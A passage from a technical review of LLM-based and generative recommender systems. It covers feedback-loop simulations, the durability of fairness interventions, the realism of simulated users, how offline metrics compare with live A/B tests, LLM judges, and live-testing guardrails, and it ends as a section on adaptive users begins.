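Nobody consumes everything a platform recommends, and Park and colleagues call their main setting a stress test. They also ran a version in which half of each user's new items came from the recommender and half from what the user actually consumed in that period. Bias and invented items remained, generally at lower levels, but accuracy moved in the opposite direction. The table shows results for A-LLMRec on MovieLens. Recall is the share of a user's real later choices that the recommendations included.

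| | Everything recommended | Half recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Change in recall from period 1 to period 5 | Fell by up to 6.19% | Rose by 23.74% |
| Users whose most heavily weighted item came from the recommender | 86% to 92% | 45% to 65% |

The second row suggests a simpler explanation for the attention result, which is that the model gives most weight to recent items, whatever their source. When the simulation halved the share of new items that came from the recommender, the share of users whose top item came from it also fell to about half, as we would expect under this explanation.

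The rise in recall is also ambiguous because the mixed version changed two things. It gave the model less of its own output, and it added fresh evidence of what people really chose, which the main version never supplied. A third version with only the real half would separate these effects. In both versions, the real choices came from the original log, so no user reacted to A-LLMRec's suggestions.

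### Letting simulated shoppers choose

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes RecLoop, a simulation in which an LLM makes the choices. It used about 5,000 simulated shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys and games. An information cocoon is a range of content that keeps narrowing because the platform shows people more of what they already chose.

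Qwen3-8B, a small open LLM, simulated every shopper. For each one, it received a written profile based on a real person's purchases, along with the shopper's most recent choices. In each cycle, the recommender offered five items and the shopper had to pick one. The simulation then added the choices to the data and retrained the recommender. It ran for 15 cycles, and Qwen3-8B updated the profiles every five cycles.

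They compared two conventional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec, which produce an item's code piece by piece. Only OneRec is built on a large language model. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity between different users' lists in the last cycle. It also shows the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item gets equal exposure and close to 1 when a few get nearly all of it.

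| Recommender | List similarity, office products | List similarity, toys | Gini for toys, first to last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to cocoons, and the office data fit this well. Two shoppers' five-item lists shared nearly two items on average with SASRec, but fewer than one with OneRec. The range of categories in each person's list also generally narrowed more slowly with the generative models.

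The results are less favourable on the toy data, where OneRec, the only LLM-based recommender of the four, ended with the most similar lists. From the first cycle to the last, both generative models concentrated exposure on fewer toys than either conventional model. Their Gini coefficients rose less, partly because they were already above 0.9 and had little room to rise. On these results, a shop that wanted customers to see more of its toys would choose Mamba4Rec, although Mamba4Rec's exposure narrowed faster than OneRec's.

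The item codes show narrowing that counts of items or categories can miss. The first part of a code identifies a broad region of the catalogue, and later parts narrow it down. For TIGER on office products, the ten most common first parts accounted for 27.0% of recommendations in the first cycle and 86.6% in the last. Within each user's list, the variety of first parts fell by 53.6%, but the variety of last parts fell by only 13.4%. TIGER was still recommending different products, but from fewer regions of the catalogue. OneRec narrowed less, with variety falling by 18.4% for first parts and 13.4% for last parts.

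Model size and the data used to build the codes also affected how much the codes narrowed. On toys, the largest OneRec model (3 billion parameters) still used 233 of the 256 possible values for the last part of the code after 15 cycles, while the smallest (0.5 billion) used 70. Basing codes on purchase patterns instead of product descriptions made TIGER's codes narrow more on office products, probably because purchase patterns already reflect popularity. For OneRec on toys, the effect was partly the opposite.

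The researchers ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences could change in another run.

### Whether the two simulations conflict

The simulations in EchoTrace and RecLoop have little in common beyond the basic loop, so their results are hard to compare. EchoTrace seems to show that LLMs make feedback loops more dangerous, while RecLoop seems to show that generative models make them milder.

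| | EchoTrace | RecLoop |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender | A-LLMRec, built on a 2022 model | TIGER and OneRec, which generate item codes |
| Conventional comparison | LightGCN | SASRec and Mamba4Rec |
| Main measure | Distance between groups of user vectors | Variety and overlap in the items shown |
| Simulated response | Consumes every item, or half from the real log | Picks one item in five |
| Data | Films, books and local businesses | Office products and toys |

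Much of the apparent disagreement between EchoTrace and RecLoop comes from how they measure differences between users. In EchoTrace, users' vectors moved further apart with the LLM than with the conventional recommender. In RecLoop's office data, users' lists stayed more different from one another with the generative models than with the conventional ones. Both results could describe a recommender that keeps its users distinct, which EchoTrace treats as polarisation and RecLoop treats as diversity. Whether this is good for users depends on how well the differences match their tastes. EchoTrace's genre data suggest that A-LLMRec's groups didn't match users' tastes, and RecLoop didn't compare its lists with real preferences.

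Both papers also found changes inside a model that weren't obvious from its recommendations. In EchoTrace, the groups separated while their genres stayed similar, and in RecLoop, TIGER's codes concentrated more sharply than its products did. A platform that monitored only the categories it showed could miss either change.

The evidence therefore shows neither direct conflict nor agreement. Running A-LLMRec and OneRec through both loops and reporting both sets of measures would show how much of the difference comes from the recommender and how much from the simulated users.

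RecLoop and EchoTrace's main setting both unrealistically assume that every new interaction comes from a recommendation. Simulated shoppers never search, hear about a product from a friend or leave without buying, so these feedback loops probably run faster than real ones.

### Individual variety and collective concentration

Two simulations by another group let users make some choices without the recommender. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories to simulate two years of shopping, retraining the recommender every month. For each purchase, a simulated customer followed a recommendation with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise the customer chose from a mixture of generally popular items, personal favourites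 and unfamiliar items.

The study measured variety with two Gini coefficients: an individual one for how unevenly each customer's purchases were spread, and a collective one for the shop as a whole. As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1, each customer's purchases became more evenly spread, and the individual Gini fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. But for most recommenders, the shop's sales concentrated on fewer items, and the collective Gini rose by up to 28%.

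A small example shows how both can happen at once:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana buys | 8 tea, 2 coffee | 5 coffee, 5 vitamins |
| Ben buys | 8 batteries, 2 coffee | 5 coffee, 5 vitamins |
| Individual Gini (each) | 0.30 | 0 |
| Collective Gini, all four products | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Ana and Ben each spread their spending more evenly, but now they buy the same things, and nobody buys tea or batteries. Both bought two kinds of product before and after, so a person's Gini can fall without that person trying more things.

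The main exception was NeuMF, a neural recommender. It made individual customers' purchases the most even and barely changed collective concentration. It also made customers up to 33% less similar to each other, while LightGCN made them up to 110% more similar. Offline accuracy would not have predicted which recommenders made customers less alike, because the only two that did, NeuMF and ItemKNN, had the highest and lowest nDCG@10 of the personalised recommenders (0.281 and 0.154).

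A second simulation, in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026) by Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, tested eight recommenders on Amazon purchases and Last.fm music listening. The Amazon results were similar to those of the first simulation. With one recommender, SpectralCF, the collective Gini rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone did. When the adoption rate went from 0.2 to 0.8, coffee purchases rose by 36% and electrical outlet purchases fell by 86%. For music, individual listening became much more even, but collective concentration changed little.

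Within the 2026 paper's simulations, individual purchases became less even from month to month at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual variety is illusory and that feedback gradually narrows what people consume.

This goes further than the evidence. Purchases also narrowed at an adoption rate of zero, where customers ignore the recommender, so recommendations can't have caused the narrowing there. A more likely cause is the rule for independent choices, which takes 40% of the options from what the customer has already bought most, so repeat purchases accumulate whatever the platform does. Isolating the effect of recommendations requires comparing adoption rates at the same date. In that comparison, individual customers' purchases were still generally spread more evenly when customers followed recommendations more often.

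These two simulations show that individual and collective variety can move in opposite directions, so a benchmark that reports only one of them could mislead about any recommender. Neither simulation included an LLM-based recommender.

### Fairness fixes after many rounds

If feedback can increase bias, a method that removes bias from one set of recommendations may not keep working. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested bias fixes over repeated model updates, in simulations or on live users. Just over half of those 24 measured only performance, not fairness. The paper also cites a survey in which 115 of 127 studies used offline tests without model updates.

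Stoecker and colleagues cite a simulation of a "people you may know" feature as evidence that a fix can succeed at first and fail later. The simulation, from *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022), had 1,000 members, 65% of them in a majority group whose members started with 30% more connections on average. Without a fix, the majority received 75.5% of the exposure in recommendations, and after 2,500 steps its members had 60% more connections.

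The researchers then required the system to show both groups in proportion to their numbers. The majority's share of exposure fell to 66.3%, close to the target of 65%, so the system would have passed a one-time audit. But the gap in connections kept growing, though more slowly. Members of the majority asked for recommendations more often, and the people they saw were more likely to connect with them. By the end, minority members had gained an average of only 2.11 connections from the fix.

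A second fix equalised the chance of gaining a connection from being recommended. It met that goal almost exactly, with 65.4% of such connections going to the majority. But the majority gained 68.7% of all new connections, counting both those who asked for recommendations and those they connected with.

Akpinar and colleagues also analysed a simpler network mathematically. New members arrive one at a time, and a share $r$ of them belong to the minority. Each new member sees recommendations in which both groups appear in proportion to their size, and accepts a person from the same group with probability $p$ and one from the other group with probability $1-p$, continuing until one connection forms. When $p$ is the same for both groups, their result for the minority's long-run share of connections can be written as

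$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\left[r + \frac{r \cdot rp}{rp + (1-r)(1-p)} + \frac{(1-r)\, r(1-p)}{r(1-p) + (1-r)p}\right].$$

The first term counts the new members, and the other two count the people they connect with. If the minority is 35% of members and $p$ is 0.7, its share settles at 33.3% with equal exposure and at about 32.2% when recommendations favour people who already have many connections. Equal exposure therefore removes only about two fifths of the long-run shortfall.

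The simulation is good evidence that a static fairness score can hide a growing gap, but it didn't test whether retraining a model undoes a fix. The formula that scored possible connections stayed the same throughout, and only the network it used as input changed. The equal-exposure fix kept meeting its target, but that target was never enough to produce equal networks.

Feedback can also improve fairness. Akpinar and colleagues describe a music simulation in which researchers reranked songs to improve gender balance, and the recommender gradually learned to make fairer recommendations by itself. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) argues that no fairness intervention is beneficial everywhere, because its effect depends on how the system's feedback works. A company that uses an LLM-based recommender would therefore need to test a fix in its own feedback loop.

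### Whether LLM-driven users behave like people

An LLM can explain its choices fluently and plausibly, but this doesn't show that a real shopper would choose the same thing. For instance, Ebrat and colleagues' simulated film ratings were less accurate overall than conventional predictions.

Predicting actions is harder still. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) gave models records of real online shopping sessions and asked for each shopper's next action. DeepSeek-R1 was right 11.86% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11.69%. The test was strict, since the model had to give the exact search query or click on the exact product, whereas RecLoop's shoppers had only five options. Both models are also now old. In the same study, fine-tuning on real sessions made models browse, compare products and end sessions in more lifelike ways. *Mirroring Users* (2025) also found that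 training on real feedback brought simulated users closer to real preferences, and it criticised other simulators for relying too much on what an LLM learned in pretraining.

*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) found a more specific fault in two LLM-based simulators, Agent4Rec and SimUSER. Both give each simulated user an activity level, which should affect how long the user browses but not what the user likes. The researchers switched low-activity users to high activity, kept their other settings the same, and showed them lists with different shares of well-matched items. The table shows Agent4Rec's average satisfaction scores on MovieLens.

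| Well-matched items in the list | Low activity | High activity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 3.18 | 7.44 |
| 5 of 20 | 3.15 | 6.99 |
| 2 of 20 | 3.06 | 6.51 |

Simulated active users were happier with the worst lists than inactive users were with the best ones. They also kept browsing and choosing films that didn't suit their profiles. In real MovieLens data, by contrast, people who rate more films tend to give lower ratings. That pattern compares different people, so it doesn't show what would happen if one person became more active, but it doesn't support the simulators' behaviour either.

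Kim and colleagues argue that this makes the satisfaction scores invalid. They are right about comparisons between groups with different activity levels. But within each column, better lists still got higher scores, so the simulator would rank these lists correctly if every recommender faced the same mix of users. The differences are small for inactive users, however, so two similar recommenders might be hard to tell apart.

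To address this, they tell the simulated user whether each page meets that person's usual standard, and force the user to leave after two poor pages in a row. This reduces the problem, but part of the improvement comes from a rule the researchers wrote, so it isn't evidence that the LLM's judgement has become more human. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) notes that many LLM-based simulators still depend on scripted interactions or are only weakly matched to real behaviour.

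RecLoop's shoppers can't leave, so even when all five products are bad, they pick one, and the recommender learns from the choice as though it were a success. One small LLM, Qwen3-8B, also plays all the shoppers. If it is biased toward certain brands or styles of description, thousands of simulated shoppers will share that bias, and the simulation may show them becoming alike for reasons unrelated to the recommender. Yang and colleagues didn't calibrate their shoppers against real interactions, and they warn against treating their effect sizes as estimates for real platforms.

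### Using a simulation without validated users

A simulation with unrealistic users can still disprove a general claim. Akpinar and colleagues' simulated network is enough to show that equal exposure doesn't guarantee equal outcomes, though not that the gap in outcomes is growing on any real social network.

Giving every recommender the same simulated users removes one source of unfairness from a comparison, but a different kind of user could still reverse the result. For example, a recommender that offers unfamiliar items may do well when users accept anything and badly when they leave after seeing a product they don't recognise. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which changing the rule for users' choices significantly changed the predicted diversity. Researchers can test for this by repeating a comparison with several adoption rates, several choice rules and different LLMs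 as users. A ranking that holds across all of these is more credible, although every simulated user might still share the same mistake.

Estimating how fast or how far a real platform will narrow requires real data. One test would start a simulation from an old log, use the recommender the platform was running at the time, and check whether the simulated users reproduce the next year's sales. The simulation would need to match which items sold, how concentrated sales became, and how often people ignored recommendations. Even a good match would support predictions only for recommenders similar to the old one, because users might respond differently to other kinds. Platforms are in the best position to run this test because most public logs don't include the recommender that produced them.

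## Offline scores compared with live A/B tests

Platforms can run an A/B test to find out whether the recommender that scores best offline is better with real users. A company that has tested many recommenders both offline and live can also calculate how often the two results agree. Few companies have published that calculation, and the best-known examples predate LLM-based recommenders.

### The record before LLMs

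Gilotte and colleagues compared offline estimates with 39 A/B tests at Criteo, which covered a few hundred billion recommendations. They didn't use ordinary ranking scores. Instead, they used inverse propensity scoring, with weights capped at 100, to estimate how many more clicks each new recommender would get. They also tried three corrections for the bias that capping adds. The simplest divides the estimate by the share of the weight that survives the cap, calculated over the whole log. This goes wrong if capping affects some customers more than others, as in an example from the paper:

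| | Registered customers | Other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of customers | 10% | 90% |
| Average reward, old recommender | 10 | 1 |
| Average reward, new recommender | 12 | 1 |
| Share of weight that survives the cap | 70% | 100% |

The new recommender raises the average reward from 1.9 to 2.1. But the simple correction gives

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7 \times 12 + 0.9 \times 1}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} \approx 1.8,$$

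so the company would reject an improvement. Correcting each group separately gives the right answer. On the real tests, too, finer corrections worked better:

| Correction | Correlation with live result | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Whole log at once | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Groups of similar requests | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
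| Each request separately | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

With the best method, a little more than half of the predicted wins were also wins in live tests. A correlation of 0.49 means that the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in live results, and this figure is uncertain because there were only 39 tests. Criteo had also recorded the probability of each recommendation it showed, an advantage that users of public datasets lack.

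Peska and Vojtas (2020), in *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, scored 800 recommenders offline on 18 metrics with a Czech travel agency, then ran 12 of them live for a month with 4,287 users. Two of the 12 that matched tours by attributes such as price and destination had the same nDCG@100, 0.21. Among users who had viewed one to five tours, one had the highest click-through rate of the 12 (1.12%) and the other had the lowest (0.56%). The one with the lower rate recommended almost no tours that the user had already seen. Peska and Vojtas suspect that people trust a list more when they recognise something in it.

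The correlation between nDCG@100 and click-through rate for these users, calculated from the published results, is about 0.31, which could easily be chance with 12 recommenders. For users who had viewed 16 or more tours, ranking scores and live results were negatively correlated. Those users may have already seen the obvious choices, so a recommender that predicts obvious choices well would be of little use to them.

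Peska and Vojtas also trained a model to predict live results from all the offline metrics. It explained 42% of the variation in click-through rates on withheld cases. The task was probably made easier by the way the data was split, because each withheld case was one recommender's result for one group of users, and the training data included the same recommender's results for other groups. In a follow-up A/B test, the recommenders that the model predicted would do well got a click-through rate of 0.69%, against 0.64% for the previous winner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

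In 2019, Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez described lessons from about 150 machine-learning models at Booking.com. They compared offline improvements with changes in business results for 23 models that classify or rank, according to *Surprise*, Data Science Central's account of their paper. The correlation between offline gains and gains in conversion (the share of visitors who book) was −0.1. With 23 models, the 90% confidence interval is about −0.44 to 0.26, so the true correlation could be weakly positive but is unlikely to be strong.

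One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was viewing. People clicked, presumably to compare them, but the number of similar options seems to have discouraged them from booking. In other cases, the old and new models produced the same output for most visitors, so their live results could differ only slightly.

Correlations like these are low partly because of which recommenders companies choose to test. Suppose the correlation between offline and live gains is 0.5 across all of a team's ideas, but the team runs A/B tests only on the top fifth by offline score. If both gains follow a bell curve, the correlation among the tested ideas falls to about 0.26, because their offline scores are similar. An offline test can therefore help a team discard bad ideas even if it ranks the good ones poorly.

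Offline and live results sometimes agree. Peska and Vojtas cite a 2017 job recommendation competition in which most of the teams invited to a live round kept up their offline performance. But they also cite a 2014 study of a Swiss news site, where the order of the best methods changed between the offline and live tests.

### How LLMs can be both behind and ahead offline

Offline comparisons of LLMs with conventional recommenders seem to contradict one another. *Benchmarking LLMs in Recommendation Tasks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RecBench, which compares 17 LLMs with conventional models on fashion, news, video, books and music. The paper reports that LLMs improve AUC by up to 5% when predicting clicks, and nDCG@10 by up to 170% when predicting the next item. But *Can LLMs Recommend as well as Modern RecSys?* (Vasile, Bompaire and colleagues, 2025), a review of recent studies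 for Criteo, concluded that LLMs were 15% to 60% behind conventional recommenders on data such as clicks and purchases.

The two papers mostly describe different uses of an LLM. The Criteo review left fine-tuned models out of its comparison and covered only prompted ones, while RecBench's gains come from fine-tuning. RecBench's own results for click prediction show both patterns:

| Approach | Best average AUC | Time per prediction |
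|---|---|---|
| Prompted LLM, no training on the task | 0.623 | 9.69 seconds |
| Conventional model using item IDs | 0.683 | 0.69 milliseconds |
| Conventional model using text features from an LLM | 0.717 | 1.32 milliseconds |
| Fine-tuned LLM | 0.758 | 7.68 seconds |

Both headline results need qualification. RecBench's 170% gain comes from BERT, a small language model from 2018, trained to generate item codes. Its average nDCG@10 was 0.188, against 0.070 for the best conventional model, and much of the lead came from the music data. On books, the conventional model beat every language model. RecBench also limited training for this task to 40,000 user histories per dataset, although the book data contained more than 136,000 items. So little training data probably favours models that have already learned from text, and a large platform has far more behavioural data.

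The Criteo review's range of 15% to 60% leaves out some of the results in its table. GPT-4 was only 3% behind on clicks from an audio service, and in a study of films and short videos, Llama 2 was 2.5% to 8.5% ahead. Vasile and colleagues attribute that lead to an outdated baseline and to LLMs' broad knowledge of films. The models in the review are old, although Zhaohui Wang's 2026 tests of DeepSeek-V4 suggest that newer models don't necessarily close the gap. Criteo sells conventional recommendation technology, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

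Neither paper tested whether its offline differences would appear in live use. Vasile and colleagues write, without citing evidence, that nDCG gains correlate strongly with A/B results. In *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026) write that metrics such as nDCG often don't correlate strongly with A/B results, and cite Gilotte and colleagues. But the correlations Gilotte and colleagues report are for reweighted click estimates, not nDCG, so they don't show which claim is right.

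### Live results from deployed systems

RecBench's conclusion that LLMs are too slow for live use is outdated. Its timings come from a single CPU, whereas the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives a response time of 36 milliseconds on GPUs for a generative recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform.

Kuaishou has published many of the live results for such systems. *OneRec* (2025) and the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) compare a single generative model with the platform's usual series of retrieval and ranking models. *OneLoc* (2025) applies the approach to local businesses, and *PROMISE* (2026) adds a model that guides the search for the next item. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026), tested on Kwai in Brazil, adds separate components for watch time, sharing and new videos. Outside Kuaishou, *UniRec* (2026) describes a generative recommender at the online marketplace Shopee.

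Some deployed systems, such as *PLUM*, start from a pre-trained LLM. The early production versions of OneRec have a similar architecture but were trained on user behaviour instead of text, so they are borderline cases of LLM-based recommenders.

| System | Compared with | Traffic on the new system | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OneRec* | Multi-stage system | 1% | Watch time +1.68% |
| *OneRec Technical Report* | Multi-stage system | 5% | Time in app +0.54% and +1.24% (two apps) |
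| *OneLoc* | Multi-stage system | 10% | Orders +17.9%, sales value +21.0% |
| *PROMISE* | Generative model with ordinary search | 5% | Time in app +0.12% and +0.13% (two apps) |
| *UniRec* | Multi-stage system | 20% | Orders +4.76%, sales value +5.60% |
| *Multi-Decoder OneRec* | OneRec with one decoder | 7% | Time in app +0.37% |

These live results are good evidence that generative recommenders can beat strong conventional systems in use. They don't show that offline gains predict the size of live gains, because a live result also depends on the baseline and the rest of the system. In the first OneRec paper, a model with a billion parameters raised watch time by 1.21% before any training on preferences. In the technical report a few months later, the generative model alone raised watch time by only 0.07% in the main app and 0.05% in the lighter version. Nearly all of the improvement in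 the table came from a second model that chose among the first one's suggestions, which an offline test of the generator alone would not have evaluated.

The measured gain also depends on the live metric. With the second model included, watch time in the main app rose by 1.98%, but time in the app rose by only 0.54%, so some of the extra viewing must have replaced other activity there. Reporting only watch time would make the same change look almost four times as large.

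### The launches nobody writes about

Every system in the table won its A/B test, but in Criteo's series of 39 tests, almost half of the improvements predicted by the best method didn't appear live. Companies have little reason to publish results for a recommender they didn't launch, so we can't use the published successes to estimate how often an offline win becomes a live one.

Selective publication can also exaggerate successes. Suppose a change really increases time in the app by 0.05%, and the A/B test has a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, roughly what the confidence intervals in *PROMISE* imply. If a company publishes only when the measured gain exceeds 0.08%, it will publish about 23% of such tests, and the average published gain will be about 0.10%, twice the true effect. Selective publication inflates large, precisely measured effects less, so it is unlikely to explain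 Shopee's gains.

Pinterest has described a failure involving conventional, non-LLM models that predict whether people will buy after seeing an advertisement. daily.dev's *Bridging the Gap*, a summary of the company's account, reports that new models reduced offline prediction error by 20% to 45% but had neutral or negative results in A/B tests. The engineers ruled out exposure bias and slow responses as the main causes and found that the models had trained on information that wasn't available when the system was running. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Pinterest — Bridging the Gap* (2026), the missing information included advertisers' targeting settings and counts of recent visits to their sites.

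An LLM-based recommender could fail in the same way if, for instance, the offline prompt contained a complete purchase history and the live prompt contained only the last few items. Better correction for exposure wouldn't fix this. Logging the exact prompts the live system sends and replaying them offline would reveal the mismatch.

### LLM judges as a substitute for live users

Since A/B tests are slow, some companies are trying LLMs as judges of recommendations. Ziabari and colleagues tested this at Netflix by asking a model to predict whether a person would play something from a row of titles or skip the row. They gave the model the person's viewing history, the titles, and details such as the time and device.

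First, they asked a capable LLM to argue for both outcomes in each of 1,246 cases. After they removed arguments that misdescribed the titles or the history, 960 cases still had a plausible argument on each side. For example, one argument might emphasise what the person had watched this week, and the other what they had watched for years. Checking a judge's explanation for factual errors therefore can't show whether its prediction is right.

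Without training, Llama 3.1 8B predicted "play" three times as often as "skip", although the test contained equal numbers of each. When the researchers instead asked whether the person would skip the row, the ratio rose to 20 to 1. More elaborate instructions mostly reduced accuracy.

Training helped much more. The researchers fine-tuned the model on what people had done, then trained it to prefer arguments for the real outcome over arguments for the opposite one. This raised its macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives plays and skips equal importance, by 32.19% relative to the untrained model. The trained model matched the evaluator Netflix already used, which relied on many hand-built features. A version trained on bare "play" and "skip" answers improved by 30.58%, so the written reasoning added little accuracy.

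The researchers checked these predictions against logged behaviour, not A/B results, so the judge could still be wrong about the unfamiliar rows that a new recommender would show. The labels also depend on the researchers' assumption that anyone who played a title had seen and skipped every row above it.

Amazon has compared an LLM judge with a live result only once. *SAER* (Liu, Regulagedda et al., 2026) asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose between two recommenders for 200 customers shopping for beauty products. One recommended items that other customers often bought together, and the other recommended items with similar descriptions. The study showed the judge each pair of lists in both orders and recorded a tie if the judge's choice changed.

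| | Bought together | Similar descriptions | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 51.5% | 33.0% | 15.5% |
| Two human experts combined | 26.0% | 16.0% | 58.0% |
| Live click-through rate | 0.619% | 0.523% | – |

The live test ran for four weeks, covered more than 10 million impressions and showed an 18.4% advantage for items bought together. The judge took about 30 minutes and cost $28. It picked the live winner, but a coin toss would have done so half the time, so one correct choice is very weak evidence. Nine correct choices in ten A/B tests would be much stronger, because guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. The two recommenders were also very different, whereas teams often need to compare small changes. Liu, Regulagedda and colleagues acknowledge both limits and plan to track the judge's choices across more live tests.

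The judge agreed with the experts' combined ratings more than the experts agreed with each other. This shows that it can apply the researchers' guidelines consistently, but customers don't shop by those guidelines. The judge also rated lists of similar products more leniently than the experts did, so a team that used it to select recommenders might end up with less varied recommendations.

### Which trustworthiness metrics have reached a live test

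Most published live tests measure clicks, viewing time, sales and whether users come back. *UniRec* treats clicks as a sign of satisfaction, and *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2025), which describes another Kuaishou system, treats likes the same way. But people also click on misleading titles and can buy things because of false claims.

The main exceptions measure which items get exposure. In the live results for OneRec-V2, engagement rose, but views of new videos fell by 44.7% in Kuaishou's main app and 36.7% in its lighter version. This is a fairness problem for people who post new videos, and a test that measured only viewers' engagement would have missed it. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* later reserved places for new videos and raised its measure of their performance by 2.09%. Fully reversing a 44.7% fall would take an 81% increase, but that test used a different app and baseline, so we can't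 tell how much of the earlier loss it would recover.

According to the *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), the LLM-driven recommender on Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, spread exposure more evenly across merchants while improving results for users and the platform. Generative recommendation therefore doesn't have to concentrate attention on established sellers.

Comparable live results for other kinds of trustworthiness are hard to find. A platform could measure factuality by counting recommendations of products it doesn't sell, and explanation quality by checking a random sample of explanations against product pages. It could measure fairness between groups of customers by comparing how often each group returns what it buys. Some of these measurements require human checking or sensitive customer data, and none can be read directly from a click log.

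### How to measure trustworthiness safely on live users

Interleaving compares two recommenders within the same list. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models*, by Amazon researchers, contrasts it with A/B testing, where each user sees only one version. In a common form called team-draft interleaving, the recommenders take turns, each adding its highest-ranked item that isn't already in the list. A coin toss before each round decides which goes first.

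Suppose recommender A ranks four tents 1, 2, 3, 4 and recommender B ranks them 3, 1, 5, 2. If A wins the first toss and B the second, the shopper sees 1, 3, 5, 2. A click on tent 5 counts for B. Because every shopper sees tents from both recommenders, differences between shoppers matter less and the test usually needs fewer people. A shop could count tents that customers kept instead of clicks, which would be closer to measuring satisfaction. Interleaving suits a chat assistant less well, since mixing two written answers would change both of them. It also can't show which recommender makes people return next month.

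A guardrail metric is one that must not get worse by more than a set amount, even if the main metric improves. If Kuaishou had allowed views of new videos to fall by at most 5%, OneRec-V2 would have failed the test despite its gains in engagement. Response time is another useful guardrail. *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of the Booking.com paper, reports that slowing the site by about 30% reduced conversion by about 0.5%. But each added guardrail makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 unrelated guardrails, each tested at the 5% significance level, at least one will fail by chance in 64% of tests of a harmless change.

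Stop conditions are rules, set before a test begins, for ending it early. A shop might decide to stop if it is confident that more than 0.3% of an assistant's recommendations are for products that don't exist. If checkers find 50 such products in the first 10,000 recommendations, the rate is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36% to 0.64%, and the test should end. The rule must allow for repeated checks. If a team looks at the results ten times and stops at the first difference that is significant at the usual 5% level, it will declare a difference about 19% of the time when there is none.

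Rollback means returning users to the previous version. For example, if a new shopping assistant starts recommending a recalled child seat, staff can switch everyone back to the old assistant while they investigate. This works only if the shop has kept the old model, prompts and product index. A shop that rents its model from another company may no longer have access to the old version. Any shop also has to remove the faulty version's interactions from future training data and customers' stored histories, or some of the error will remain after the rollback.

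### What an A/B test can miss

Many A/B tests are too short to detect slow changes. The test in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* lasted five days. *PROMISE* and *Multi-Decoder OneRec* report seven-day tests, the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) a ten-day test, and *PIT* (2026) a 24-day test. A week may be enough to measure clicks, but people can't tell whether a holiday recommendation was good until they have taken the trip. Short tests also give people little time to change their habits, so researchers have run some experiments for much longer.

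A/B tests also assume that the version one group sees doesn't affect the other group, and limited stock can make this false. Suppose a hotel has 100 rooms and normally sells 50 to each half of a website's visitors. A new recommender promotes the hotel to one half, who book 60 rooms and leave only 40 for the others. The test shows 50% more bookings with the new recommender, but the hotel has still sold only 100 rooms, and it would sell no more if everyone got the new version. Testing in some cities and not others can reduce this interference, but there are far fewer cities than visitors to compare.

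A small test can hide feedback for a similar reason. In the earlier watch-time example, deploying a prediction of 10 minutes raised the average watch time from 10 to 15 minutes. If the effect worked through a video's popularity across the whole platform, a test on 5% of users would raise the average to only 10.25 minutes, because the other 95% would still see the old recommender's results.

The two versions often share training data as well. If a new recommender introduces people to unfamiliar products and some become popular, the old one can learn from those purchases and start recommending the same products. The difference between the two groups then shrinks, and the test underestimates the new recommender's contribution. Harm can spread the same way if the old version learns from clicks on the new one's misleading recommendations. Giving each version its own training data prevents this,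 but a recommender with 5% of the traffic then learns from only that share of the new data and may perform worse in the test than after a full launch.

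## Experiments on users who adapt

People's behaviour changes as they become familiar with a recommender over months of use. At least four things can change, and each leaves different traces in a log.

| What changes | Example | What a log would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how the system works | A shopper finds that naming a budget brings better suggestions | More detailed requests, if the log keeps their wording |
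| Attempts to steer the system | A listener skips a song they like, to avoid hearing more like it | A skip that looks like any other |
| Habits or trust | A shopper stops checking the assistant's claims, or opens it less often | Faster purchases or fewer visits, without the reason |
| Tastes | A listener comes to love jazz after months of hearing it | More jazz plays |

If the log includes requests, changes in what users know about the system are the easiest to detect. Other changes are harder to identify because the same log entries fit several explanations. More jazz plays could mean that the listener's taste has changed, that the listener wants the system to suggest more jazz, or that the home page now shows more jazz. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to control what people see or believe, sometimes for more than a year.

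### Why someone might skip a song they like

Recommenders usually treat a user's response as information about the item, so a skip means the person didn't want the song. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) models a user who also considers how the system will use the response.

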